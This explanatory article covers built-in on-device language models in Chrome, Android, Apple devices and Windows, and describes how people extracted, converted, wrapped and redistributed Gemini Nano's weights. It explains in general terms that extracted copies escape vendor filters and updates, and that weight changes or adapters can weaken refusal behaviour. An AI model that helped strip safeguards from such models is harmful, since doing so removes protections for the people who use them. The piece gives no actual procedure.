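# Repurposing and safety removal of language models extracted from phones and browsers

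## Built-in language models and the ways to reach them

A built-in language model is a language model that a browser or operating system installs and manages on the user's device. Google includes Gemini Nano in the Chrome browser and Android phones. Apple's model runs on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Microsoft has had two, Phi Silica in Windows and Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser, and is replacing both. People mostly use these models through features such as summaries, suggested replies and proofreading. By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million Android devices, according to Google (2026).

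The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT run in data centres, and users receive only the answers. A built-in model, by contrast, is stored in full on the user's device. People have used this access to extract such models and run them in other software, build tools around them, and adapt them to new tasks. These acts differ considerably in what they take from the vendor and in which safeguards they leave in place.

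Vendors move models onto devices for mostly practical reasons. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025), written by two Google engineers, cites offline availability and the lack of per-request charges, which would add up for frequent tasks such as proofreading. Microsoft's *Prompt API*, the documentation for the model in Edge, also lists privacy, since the text never leaves the device, and the savings from downloading the model once for all websites in the browser.

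Built-in browser models need disk space and suitable hardware. Chrome's models occupy about 4 GB, but the browser downloads them only if about 20 GB are free (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). Edge required the same 20 GB when its built-in model was Phi-4-mini, plus a graphics processor with at least 5.5 GB of memory.

### What the vendor installs

Most of the download is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, determine what it outputs. A model with 3.8 billion parameters has 3.8 billion of these numbers. The software splits input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Anyone who has the weights, the tokenizer that splits the text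 and a program that implements the architecture has a working copy of the model.

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision in training, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 GB, too much for many phones and laptops. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 2 GB but loses some precision. To limit this loss, vendors such as Apple, according to its June 2026 overview of its models, use quantization-aware training, in which developers simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. An outsider who finds a built-in model on a device therefore usually gets the compressed version, while the developer keeps the more precise one.

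A device has no room for a separate multi-billion-parameter model for each feature. Chen and Iyengar describe how Google gets round this in Chrome: the features share one base model, and a feature that needs special behaviour brings a small adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The usual way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

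W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000. Training adjusts only the 96,000 numbers in B and A, about 1% as many as in W.

The adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Every new base version of Gemini Nano in Chrome needs a new set of LoRA weights, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) similarly warns Windows developers with custom adapters for Phi Silica that they will have to act when its successor arrives.

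Vendors restrict a model's output both through its weights and through controls outside them. The weights encode refusal behaviour, a trained tendency to decline certain requests. Developers add this behaviour after the initial training, using example answers and feedback that rewards some answers over others. Because it is only a tendency, it can vary with the wording of a request. It is also stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, and someone who can change those weights can weaken it.

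A safety filter is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Apple lists both alignment in post-training and "language-specific guardrail models" as safety measures for its models. Microsoft's published card for Phi Silica describes a filter that checks both prompts and answers in categories such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can set the strictness for each category, but Microsoft states that the system always withholds material of the highest severity. The card does not name fraud or malicious code as categories, so this filter may do little against a request for a phishing email, and protection would depend mostly on the model's refusal behaviour.

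### The four cases in late 2026

The official interface is the programming interface through which the vendor intends other software to use the built-in model. An open counterpart is an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for download, that belongs to the same family as the built-in model and is similar in size. Researchers can experiment freely on open counterparts, and a person who can download one may have little reason to extract the built-in model.

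| Built-in model | Parameters | Where it runs | Official interface | Open counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 2 or 4 billion in Chrome | Chrome on computers; recent Android phones | Prompt API and task-specific APIs in Chrome; ML Kit GenAI Prompt API on Android | Gemma (for Gemini Nano 4: Gemma 4 E2B and E4B) |
| Apple's AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices with the version 27 systems | Foundation Models framework | None in the same family |
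| Phi Silica | 3.8 billion | Windows Copilot+ PCs | Windows AI APIs | Phi-3.5-mini |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Edge, until November 2026 | Prompt API in Edge | Phi-4-mini-instruct |

Gemini Nano is one name for several sets of weights. Chrome estimates the speed of the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a larger or smaller variant, for example with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. A website cannot find out through the interface which variant it is using. For narrow tasks such as summarising, Chrome can instead use a much smaller model, Gemma 197M, as Google (2026) announced at its I/O conference. Since Chrome 148, released in May 2026, websites can prompt Gemini Nano directly through the Prompt API, for which Google (2026) lists text, images and audio as inputs.

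On phones, nano-v3 runs on the Pixel 10 and the Galaxy S26, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, entered developer preview in April 2026, with a general release planned for later in the year. It has a fast variant built on Gemma 4 E2B and a more capable one built on Gemma 4 E4B. The E stands for "effective" parameters, counted in billions. Google optimized Gemini Nano 4 further for Android devices, so results from Gemma 4 are good evidence about how Gemini Nano 4 behaves but not direct measurements of it.

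Apple's version 27 systems include two on-device models. One of them, AFM 3 Core, continues the roughly 3-billion-parameter line that Apple opened to app developers in 2025. In Apple's own side-by-side comparison, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. Experiments on the 2025 model therefore tested a weaker model than AFM 3 Core.

The second model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs only on Apple's most capable hardware. It has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. All of them are kept in flash memory, the device's long-term storage, and the software loads a selection into working memory for each prompt. A phone can therefore hold a model too large for its working memory. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, all the AFM 3 models are distilled from Google's Gemini models, meaning that they learned partly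 from the larger models' outputs. Apple has released no open-weight model of this family, though it has offered developers a toolkit for training adapters. Apps reach the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, the framework also accepts cloud models from other companies.

Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, the language model built into its Copilot+ PCs, with Aion Instruct. Phi Silica derives from Phi-3.5-mini, an open-weight model, but Microsoft tuned it for the neural processing unit, a chip for AI workloads in these PCs. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* notes that no other version of Phi has this optimization. Aion Instruct has 2.3 billion parameters and accepts inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for Phi Silica. Al-Joundi scheduled it for testers in late November and for ordinary Windows users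 in late January 2027, so most Copilot+ PCs still have Phi Silica in early December 2026.

Microsoft has already made the change in Edge. In June the company acknowledged that Phi-4-mini's hardware demands limited the number of devices that could run it (Microsoft, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that on November 19 Microsoft made Aion Instruct the browser's model and published its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows open-weight releases, also recorded the publication in *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026).

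Anyone can download Edge's built-in model from a public website, so there is little reason to extract it from the browser. Faisal reports that Microsoft plans a further optimized version for Windows and will pair it with a content-moderation model.

### Three degrees of access

A website or app that uses the official interface passes a prompt to the browser or operating system and gets text back. The weights stay where the vendor put them and are unchanged, so the model's refusal behaviour is intact. Any safety filter the vendor has added to the interface also still applies.

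The vendor can also impose usage limits. Microsoft requires developers to obtain an authorization or token before calling Phi Silica's interface, does not offer the model in China, and caps input length. It is also adding an invisible watermark to text generated by Aion Instruct, to meet certain regions' rules on the provenance of AI-generated text.

The official interface also lets the vendor control which model runs. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when it starts, downloads it in full while the old one keeps working, and then switches to it. It deletes the model if disk space runs low, if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the user has failed other eligibility criteria for 30 days. Phi Silica updates install automatically through Windows Update, and Microsoft's *KB5079266* (2026) describes one from February. The move to Aion Instruct will also come through Windows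 Update, and Al-Joundi expects that most app developers will not need to do anything. If a vendor learned that its model readily wrote something dangerous, it could use these mechanisms to correct or remove the model.

Even on Windows, the protections have gaps. App developers choose how strict the filter is, above a minimum that Microsoft sets. Phi Silica's interface also accepts custom adapters, as an experimental feature. An adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing its original weights, so a developer could use one to alter the model's refusals without copying the model. The filter would still check the output.

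A wrapper is software that calls the built-in model through its official interface and offers it in another form, without copying the weights. For example, it might present a browser's model as a command-line tool or as a local service for other programs. Because the weights are the same, so is the refusal behaviour. The vendor's filter and updates also still apply. Usage limits are weakened the most, because the vendor gave access to one program, on terms its developer accepted, and the wrapper extends that access to people and programs the vendor did not plan for. The wrapper's developer may also choose the filter settings and standing instructions for everyone who uses it. If the vendor withdraws the model, the wrapper stops working.

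A person possesses the weights when they hold a copy that they can run in software they choose. They can get one by extraction, which means copying a built-in model's weights out of the product that installed them. Downloading an open-weight model puts a person in much the same technical position. The copy retains the model's refusal behaviour, but the holder can remove it. A separate safety filter applies only if the holder also copies it and chooses to run it. Access tokens and regional restrictions have no effect. Licence terms may still bind the holder in law, but the vendor's software no longer enforces them. The vendor can neither update nor delete the copy, so new releases of Chrome do not change the copies of Gemini Nano that people have published online.

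Vendors can do little to rule out extraction entirely. A model that works offline has to be on the device in full, along with any key needed to decrypt it, because a processor can compute only with weights it can read. Since the owner controls the device, encryption and system permissions can make copying the model much harder, but seldom impossible for an owner with enough skill and time.

Wrapping a model can be hard to distinguish from possessing it from the outside. Suppose a program starts Chrome invisibly in the background, sends prompts to Gemini Nano and shows the answers in its own window. This looks like an independent chatbot to the user, but the program has not extracted the model. Chrome downloaded the weights and still loads and runs them, while the program only exchanges text with Chrome. The chatbot stops answering if the user uninstalls Chrome or switches off on-device AI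 in Chrome's settings. Kerns reports that the setting removes the models and keeps Chrome from installing them again.

The background program needs an official Chrome, which comes with Google's update mechanism. Linux distributions package Chromium, the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, those packages lack an internal Google component, so they never download the model, and the interface reports it as unavailable on any hardware.

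Whether a case counts as possession depends on whose software runs the model, because Chrome can apply Google's limits and updates only while Chrome runs it. Uninstalling the browser is a handy test, but it can mislead. A separate program that reads Chrome's weights from the disk and runs them in its own engine would also fail once Chrome and its files were gone, yet it counts as possession because Google does not control that engine.

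## Running copied weights outside the browser

By June 2024, people had copied Gemini Nano's weights out of Chrome and posted them online. Google had announced a few weeks earlier, at its I/O conference, that Chrome would include the model. At least one of these people ran a copy in software Google had published. Others then tried, with much less success, to convert the weights into the general formats researchers use.

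### The first copies

One copy has a page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The uploader took the weights from Canary, a test version of Chrome that Google updates almost daily, and said they appeared to be in TensorFlow Lite, a format Google designed for running trained models on phones and other small devices. MediaPipe, Google's free toolkit for on-device AI, can run language models in this format, so the uploader loaded the copied weights into one of Google's MediaPipe sample programs, a web page with one box for the prompt and another for the answer. The page describes this set-up but doesn't report any test of the answers' quality.

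The sample program opened in a browser tab but did not use Chrome's official interface. The web page's own software loaded the weights and ran the model, so the uploader had a copy of the model and not just a wrapper around Chrome's interface.

Google's choice of engine made copied weights easier to run outside Chrome. Chen and Iyengar explain that LiteRT-LM, which runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, also runs open models through MediaPipe, so the public toolkit could handle a file meant for the browser. Newer files may be harder to reuse. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, Chrome 148 runs the model in a closed-source engine by default and offers LiteRT-LM only as an experimental setting.

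Other people noticed the copies quickly. Browsertech Digest came across one by June 25, while testing the new interface for *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024). It expected Google to release the weights itself if it opened the interface to all Chrome users. Google opened the interface in May 2026 but still had not published the weights.

The file sizes suggest that the copies were real, although some people doubted it. In the Hugging Face discussion *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, one user reasoned that the site's staff would have deleted a genuine copy within half an hour. At least four accounts posted a weights file of 1.78 GB: wave-on-discord (*gemini-nano*), oongaboongahacker (*Gemini-Nano*), nirajandhakal (*Gemini-nano*), and dejanseo (*gemini_nano_v1*). These accounts could have copied from one another, but Willison (2024) provides stronger, independent evidence. He reported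 in *Chrome Prompt Playground* that Canary had downloaded a model file of about 1.7 GB to his computer. The sizes agree, because 1.78 billion bytes is about 1.7 GB in the binary units that some systems use.

Some copies can also be checked more rigorously. Chrome's model package includes a signed list of hashes, short digital fingerprints that the browser uses to verify its download. The uploads by wave-on-discord and dejanseo include the folder where Chrome keeps this list. If the list is intact, anyone can test whether the posted weights are the ones Google signed.

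Copying continued as Google changed the model. By November 2024, dejanseo had posted a later file of 3.17 GB (*gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*). In January 2026, SanFengLee added files to a collection labelled as Gemini Nano from Chrome (*Upload 6 files*).

### What conversion changes

A TensorFlow Lite file suits a program that only needs a model's output. It arranges the weights for speed on small devices, and the engine that reads it only calculates forward, from the prompt to the next token. Researchers often need more than the output. To study why a model refuses a request, for example, they may record its intermediate results as it processes the text. To train a model, they measure how far its output was from the desired one, then work backwards to find how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error.

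PyTorch, the most widely used research library, supports both inspecting and training models. It needs the weights as arrays of ordinary numbers, with each array labelled by its place in the model. Conversion unpacks the compressed weights into these arrays, so it can turn a file fit only for running the model into one that researchers can inspect and train.

Training also needs more precise numbers than a 4-bit file can store. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Most training steps change a weight by much less than the gap between those values, so rounding cancels the change. A 32-bit file is precise enough for these small changes to add up.

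Around July 2024, lunahr posted a conversion in PyTorch's own format, *gemini-nano-pytorch*. QuietImpostor posted another, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors / model.safetensors*, in safetensors, a simple format that holds only arrays and cannot carry hidden code. Around October, QuietImpostor posted a second, smaller conversion, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, and also published the conversion program.

### Counting parameters from file sizes

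In 2024, Google had two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Browsertech Digest's writer could not tell which one was in Chrome, and the size of the Chrome file does not settle it. A file of 1.78 GB contains 14.24 billion bits:

14.24 billion bits ÷ 3.25 billion parameters ≈ 4.4 bits per parameter

14.24 billion bits ÷ 1.8 billion parameters ≈ 7.9 bits per parameter

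Developers commonly quantize models to either 4 or 8 bits, so both answers are plausible.

The sizes of the converted files suggest that the copies are very probably of the 3.25-billion-parameter version. Hugging Face's scan of lunahr's 13 GB file lists a data type that uses 4 bytes per number, which gives 3.25 billion parameters. If the model had 1.8 billion parameters, each would take up about 7.2 bytes, which matches no standard format. The second conversion, by QuietImpostor, is 6.49 GB, which fits 3.25 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, another common precision.

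| Upload | Approximate date | File size | Storage per parameter, assuming 3.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Chrome file (wave-on-discord and others) | June 2024 | 1.78 GB | 4.4 bits |
| PyTorch conversion (lunahr) | July 2024 | 13 GB | 32 bits (4 bytes) |
| First safetensors conversion (QuietImpostor) | Before October 2024 | 13 GB | 32 bits (4 bytes) |
| Second safetensors conversion (QuietImpostor) | October 2024 | 6.49 GB | 16 bits (2 bytes) |
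| Later Chrome file (dejanseo) | By November 2024 | 3.17 GB | 7.8 bits |

At exactly 4 bits each, the 3.25 billion weights in the first Chrome file would take up 1.63 GB. The file is 0.15 GB larger, probably because it also contains the scaling factors a program needs to turn the 4-bit codes back into weights, and because Google stored some parts more precisely.

A 13 GB conversion is about seven times the size of the 1.78 GB Chrome file, but it does not restore the precision that Google's quantization removed. Suppose training gave one weight the value 0.1374, and the nearest value that the 4-bit format allows is 0.14. The Chrome file records only 0.14. A converter can write this weight as the 32-bit number 0.14000000, but it cannot determine from the file whether the original was 0.1374 or 0.1421.

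QuietImpostor labelled the 6.49 GB conversion as version 2, so it may come from the later Chrome file of 3.17 GB. That file has almost 8 bits available for each parameter, and an 8-bit weight can take 256 values. If the 6.49 GB conversion does come from that file, it preserves Google's weights more faithfully than the 13 GB conversions do, at half their size.

### Whether the conversions worked

To run a model from its labelled arrays, a program also needs to know how many layers there are, what each layer calculates and in which order. Developers of open models publish this information as code and in a configuration file, but outsiders who had Gemini Nano's weights did not have its code.

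In *Error when running*, Dev68 tried to load the first safetensors conversion with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for language models. Loading failed because the library did not recognize the architecture. Someone replied that Transformers had no code for Gemini Nano and that plans to write some "haven't gotten far". Dev68 suggested running the model in a web browser instead, but was told that someone would still have to write the same code for the browser version of the library.

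The second conversion ran into a similar problem in January 2025. Johntaber, in *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, suggested that it might be the best small model available and asked a specialist in compressed models to quantize it. The specialist agreed but then found that the configuration file did not name an architecture, so neither Transformers nor llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, could identify the model type.

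QuietImpostor seems to have tried to work around the missing code by fitting Gemini Nano's weights into the published architecture of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The name of another QuietImpostor upload, *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied-V2 / model.safetensors*, suggests this. The file is 15.1 GB, or about 3.8 billion parameters at 4 bytes each, which is half a billion more than the other conversions contain. QuietImpostor may have duplicated or added arrays to match Gemma's layout.

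The converters may also have copied their tokenizer files from Xenova's *gemini-nano*, since the files in both lunahr's and QuietImpostor's uploads are the same size as the ones there. If they did, they assumed that this tokenizer matched the weights in Chrome. A mismatch would ruin the output, because the model would receive the wrong number for each word.

The converted weights may still be correct, and they might work well once somebody writes the missing code. A simple test would be to compare how Chrome's model and a converted copy answer the same prompts, but nobody appears to have published one. There is therefore better evidence that the original file ran in MediaPipe than that any conversion ran in a research library. This matters for claims about modified copies of Gemini Nano because most training methods need a working conversion.

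### What a copy lacks

A person who copies only the weights file from Chrome doesn't get the components that accompany it, such as adapters trained for particular tasks. Chrome's proofreading feature relies on one of these adapters, according to Google, and the browser checks daily for new versions. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* describes another that improves summaries. The copied base model can still proofread or summarize, but without Google's extra training for those tasks.

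People can copy adapters too. Around June 2024, wave-on-discord posted a 119 MB adapter, about a fifteenth the size of the base weights, in *gemini-nano-adapter*.

Chrome also keeps the instructions for some tasks in separate files from the model's 3 GB of weights. DEJAN's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* reconstructs the scam-detection instructions, which Chrome stores in a configuration file. They tell the model that it is "a web page text scanner" and ask it to review the page's text carefully. Someone who copied only the weights would have to write their own instructions, and might get quite different results from the same model.

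A copied model also needs surrounding software to hold an ordinary conversation. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. When a website uses the Prompt API, it labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and Chrome prepares the input for the model. Chrome also drops the oldest exchanges when a conversation exceeds the 9,216-token limit, and it can make an answer follow a format the website specifies. The sample program for the 2024 copy passed the user's text to the engine unchanged. Without the markers, a model may continue the user's text instead of answering it, so a copy's poor answers may be due to the missing format rather than the quality of the weights.

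The file lists of the early uploads show no separate safety filter, which leaves only the model's own refusal behaviour. dejanseo also posted the closed-source library that contains Chrome's engine for running the model.

Without updates, the copies from 2024 have also fallen behind. By August 2025, Chrome had moved on to a version called v3Nano.

### Whether Chrome's model was really Gemma 4

In May 2026, news spread that Chrome was downloading a 4 GB file without asking users, and people disagreed about what it contained. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) identified it as Gemini Nano. Another claim was that the file was Gemma 4, the newest of Google's open-weight models. If so, anyone who extracted it would have had a model that Google already offered for download.

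One reason for the claim was that Chrome's model often calls itself Gemma. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* reports this, but also quotes answers in which the model calls itself "Gemini 1.0 Pro", an early model that Google ran in data centres. These answers cannot all be right. A language model cannot look up the name of its own file. When asked what it is, it produces a likely answer based on its training, which may include text about or written by other models. Chrome's model is also unreliable on simple facts. Gizmodo's *The Tiny AI Model That Lives Inside the Chrome Browser Hallucinates* reports that it referred to a "President John F. Lincoln".

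Chrome's own version records are better evidence. In *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (Leung, 2025), a developer asked in August 2025 how to find out which model her browser was using. Another user replied that Chrome's diagnostic page gave the name v3Nano and a version number beginning with the date June 30, 2025. A commenter in the forum thread *Gemma Gem* found the same name and version in April 2026, and *You can finally use the new Prompt API* lists them again for Chrome 148 in May. Google only began previewing the phone model built on Gemma 4 in April 2026, so a version already on people's computers in August 2025 is very unlikely to be Gemma 4.

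Google could have replaced the file and kept the old version number, but the file sizes make this unlikely for the last weeks before the dispute. The April commenter reported a folder of 4,072.13 MiB (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). The weights file measured in May was 4,269,932,544 bytes, or 4,072.125 MiB, which matches the April figure when rounded. No such measurement exists from August 2025, so the version number is the only evidence for the earlier months. The unchanged version number also suggests that Google rarely changed the model, so a copy made in August 2025 would probably still have matched Chrome's model nine months later.

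The version number of v3Nano applies to computers with a suitable graphics processor. For other computers, Chrome had a smaller, 2.7 GB file, also called v3Nano, with a version dated August 14, 2025. That date is also well before Gemma 4.

The confusion has some basis, because Gemini Nano and Gemma are closely related. Jax (2025) asked about this in *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?* in May 2025. Kenji Baheux, a Chrome product manager, replied by quoting Google's announcement of Gemma 3n, an open-weight model for phones and laptops. According to the passage, the next generation of Gemini Nano would have the same architecture and would come to Chrome and Android. Two models with the same architecture can still have different weights if they were trained differently. v3Nano may be Gemma 3n with further training or a model that Google trained separately on the same design, and the version records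 do not show which.

Gemma 4 did appear in Chrome soon afterwards, as a test. When PiunikaWeb (2026) tried the browser's models on a MacBook Air in June, a Gemma model worked, while Gemini Nano failed Chrome's hardware check. Another PiunikaWeb article describes a new setting in Canary that would switch all built-in AI interfaces to Gemma 4. The writer could not confirm that the setting had taken effect, because Chrome still listed the model as available for download. Google would have had little reason to add this setting if Chrome had already been running Gemma 4 in May, so the file behind the dispute was almost certainly v3Nano.

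### Phones, Apple devices and Copilot+ PCs

All of the copies with a stated source came from Chrome on desktop computers, rather than from an Android phone, an Apple device or a Copilot+ PC. This is only weak evidence that nobody has copied the models on those devices, because someone could extract a model without publishing it.

Chrome on a desktop computer was an easy target because it stores the weights as an ordinary file that the computer's owner can read, and in 2024 Google's public software could run that file. Android phones keep Gemini Nano in AICore, a system service that apps share, and phones generally restrict access to system files much more than desktop computers do. Phi Silica is tuned for the neural processing unit, so a copy would be less convenient to run elsewhere than the open Phi-3.5-mini. Apple's model has no open counterpart, so a working copy would give outsiders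 something they could not otherwise download.

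## Putting built-in models into other products

A developer who wants a built-in model in another product can either redistribute it, by including a copy of the vendor's weights in the product, or borrow it, by sending prompts to the copy the vendor has already installed on the user's device, as a wrapper does. The people who posted Gemini Nano's weights online in 2024 were redistributing them, although as bare files rather than as part of a finished product.

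Users of a finished product may not notice whether it includes its own copy of the model or borrows the one already on their device. A developer who redistributes the model adds gigabytes to the product and needs the right to distribute copies. A product that borrows the model can be tiny, but it works only on devices that have the model.

It is hard to know whether any company sells a product containing extracted weights, since it would have good reason to hide this. Developers are open about using built-in models where they are already installed. For example, LangChain's *ChromeAI* documents an experimental connector between Gemini Nano in Chrome and LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models.

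### apfel: Apple's model as a command and a server

apfel, German for "apple", is a free program that lets people use the Mac's built-in model from the command line. Franz Enzenhofer released it in March 2026. At the time, developers could reach the model only by writing code in Swift, Apple's programming language. apfel is a small Swift program that does this for them: it takes a prompt, passes it to Apple's official interface and prints the answer as text. A user can therefore combine the model with other commands, for instance to summarise recent changes to a project's code.

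apfel can also run as a local server that imitates the interface OpenAI offers for its cloud models. Many programs already support that interface, so they can switch to Apple's model once the user changes the address they send requests to. Other developers have used the server to build a browser-based chat page, an assistant that reads the user's files and calendar, and a tool that puts Apple's model behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of these products has to include a model, and their users pay no charges per request.

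apfel cannot enlarge the model's context window, which holds the prompt and the answer together. On Macs with an M1 or M2 chip, and on any Mac still running macOS 26, the window is 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. A 3,500-token document leaves fewer than 600 tokens for the answer. Newer Macs with at least 12 GB of memory get 8,192 tokens on macOS 27, according to apfel's documentation, because they run the larger AFM 3 Core Advanced. For long chats, apfel can drop or summarise earlier messages, but the model then loses some of what the user told it.

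The operating system also limits how many requests the model handles at once. An Apple engineer explained in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that extra requests may have to wait, so a local server that several programs share could become slow even if apfel itself works correctly.

Apple's guardrails stay in force, and they sometimes block harmless prompts. apfel has a more permissive mode, which only turns on a setting that Apple built into the framework. When apfel runs as a server, whoever starts it chooses the mode for every program that connects. The setting does not remove the refusal behaviour in the weights, and an Apple engineer warned developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the model may still refuse some requests with the guardrails off. The setting also may not cover every kind of output. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation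 for sports data*, a developer who wanted structured data on iOS 27 reported that the guardrails had blocked a harmless sporting name, and asked how to get the leniency available for plain text.

*Testing Apple's On-Device LLM* describes an independent test of an early version of apfel on 15 kinds of task. The tester used a MacBook Air with an M1 chip and 8 GB of memory, among the least powerful Macs that can run the model, and published times for 12 of the tasks:

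| Task | Time in seconds | Tester's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 3.8 | Found all of them |
| Summarising | 6–7 | Good on repetitive text |
| Classifying sentiment | 6.6 | Perfect |
| Following format instructions | 6.7 | Exact |
| Creative writing | 6.9 | Decent haikus |
| Remembering earlier messages | 6.9 | Remembered the facts |
| Producing structured data | 7.1 | Valid |
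| Translating | 7.4 | Accurate in three languages |
| Writing simple code | 9.4 | Clean |
| Basic reasoning | 11.5 | Showed its working |
| Comparing and analysing | 12.4 | Solid but slow |
| Writing complex code | 30.5 | Correct but very slow |

The tests took 9.4 seconds on average, but the complex coding task raised that average considerably. Half of the published times are 7 seconds or less. The tester concluded that apfel suits short tasks with sensitive text and is too slow for interactive products or large volumes of work.

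These results are a reasonable guide to speed on an old Mac. They are weaker evidence of quality, because one person judged the answers and did not run another model on the same tasks. The test also overstates how reliably the model declines questions it can't answer. It declined to guess the winners of the 2027 Oscars, but apfel's documentation warns that when users press it for its training cutoff date, it invents a different one each time.

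Apple announced its own command-line tool for the model, fm, in June 2026 and shipped it with macOS 27 in September. Like apfel, fm can run a local server in OpenAI's format. In tests by Enzenhofer's project on an M2 Mac, a single short prompt took 0.35 seconds through apfel and 0.30 seconds through fm, so wrapping the model adds very little time. According to the project, apfel's main remaining advantages are that it runs on macOS 26, lets the model call outside tools and works with more existing software.

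### Microlink: Chrome's model on a server

Microlink sells a service that automatically visits web pages to take screenshots, make PDFs and extract information. Microlink's *Call Chrome Built-in AI from Node.js without a GPU* (2026) explains how the company added Gemini Nano to the browsers on its servers. The company's usual extraction software relies on labels in a page's code for details like the title and author, and it wanted a model for pages that lack clear labels.

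The first obstacle was that Microlink's servers run Chrome for Testing, an edition of Chrome for automated work. This edition does not update itself and lacks the component that downloads Gemini Nano. It listed the model as available for download but never fetched it.

Microlink therefore used an ordinary desktop copy of Chrome to download the model, then copied the weights and the files that adapt them to particular tasks into a package for its servers. On each server, Chrome for Testing loads the copied files and answers prompts through Google's official interface.

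This arrangement combines borrowing with extraction. Google's browser still runs the model, so Microlink did not have to write an engine or work out the prompt format. But Microlink copied the weights to machines where Google had not installed them. The browsers on those machines do not update themselves, so each keeps its version of the model until Microlink supplies another. Google therefore has much less control over Gemini Nano there than in ordinary Chrome.

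Microlink's servers have no graphics processors, but Chrome also accepts computers without one if they have 16 GB of memory and at least four processor cores, as these servers do. The company can summarise a page or ask questions about it on hardware it already uses, without paying another company for each token. It published no measurements of speed or accuracy, so it is unclear how much work such a server can handle.

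Microlink also presents the setup as private because the page's text never leaves Chrome, which runs on Microlink's server. The text does not go to a separate AI company, but customers still have to trust Microlink with it, which they would not have to do if the model ran on their own computers.

Many developers of desktop applications build a browser window into their product with the Chromium Embedded Framework, which uses Chrome's open-source code. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, neither these products nor Linux packages of Chromium can download Gemini Nano, so the user of an application that borrows the model must also have official Chrome.

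### Why developers may prefer an open-weight model

A developer who ships an openly licensed model avoids most of these problems. Aion Instruct's MIT licence, for example, lets developers modify the model and include it in a commercial product. The model's context window is also about eight times the size of the one on an M1 Mac.

Developers who extract a model can also keep using the version they tested. Apple offers no way to keep an older version of its built-in model, and an Apple engineer advised developers to check for worse results whenever an operating system update changes it. After such an update, an app that sorted customer messages correctly might sort some of them differently, even though its developer has changed nothing.

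Vendors can also withdraw features. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps used custom adapters asked when Apple would release training tools for its version 27 systems. Apple replied that it no longer supports adapters on those systems. With an open-weight model, the developer could have kept the model and its adapter.

Borrowing a built-in model still makes sense for small, occasional tasks. A download of several gigabytes is hard to justify for a program that only tidies clipboard text, and the vendor has already adapted the built-in model to the device. Developers who use an open-weight model also have to arrange any safety filter themselves.

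### What the vendors' terms allow

Apple distinguishes between using its model and copying it. Its developer agreement forbids members of its developer programme to redistribute Apple's software, host it on a server or reverse engineer it, except where the agreement or the law allows. The agreement's definition of that software includes macOS and anything else Apple provides under the programme, which on a natural reading covers the built-in model.

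The same restriction probably applies to the model files in Apple's adapter toolkit. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the toolkit includes files for the 2025 model that developers can run on a Mac or Linux machine. They can therefore get a copy without extracting it from a device, but they must first join the programme and accept the toolkit's terms. They can train and test adapters locally, but need Apple's approval to deploy them in an app.

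Apple lets apps use its built-in model if developers follow its acceptable-use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" to support them. A clause that a developer quotes in *Can output images from imagePlaygroundSheet be used as input for third-party video* also bars developers from using the output of an Apple model to train or improve another AI model. Apple reorganised its AI terms in June and updated those on access to its models, according to AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026).

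The terms are less clear about products that call Apple's fm tool. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes a notice that forbids programmatic use of Apple's models "except as expressly permitted". Scripts are evidently allowed, since Apple promotes the tool for them in *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK*. The developer asks whether this permission extends to an app he distributes to others. apfel calls Apple's framework directly, so the notice for fm does not obviously apply to it.

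Apple can also limit use without going to court, because its usage terms for Apple Intelligence allow it to restrict automated or excessive use and to remove features without notice.

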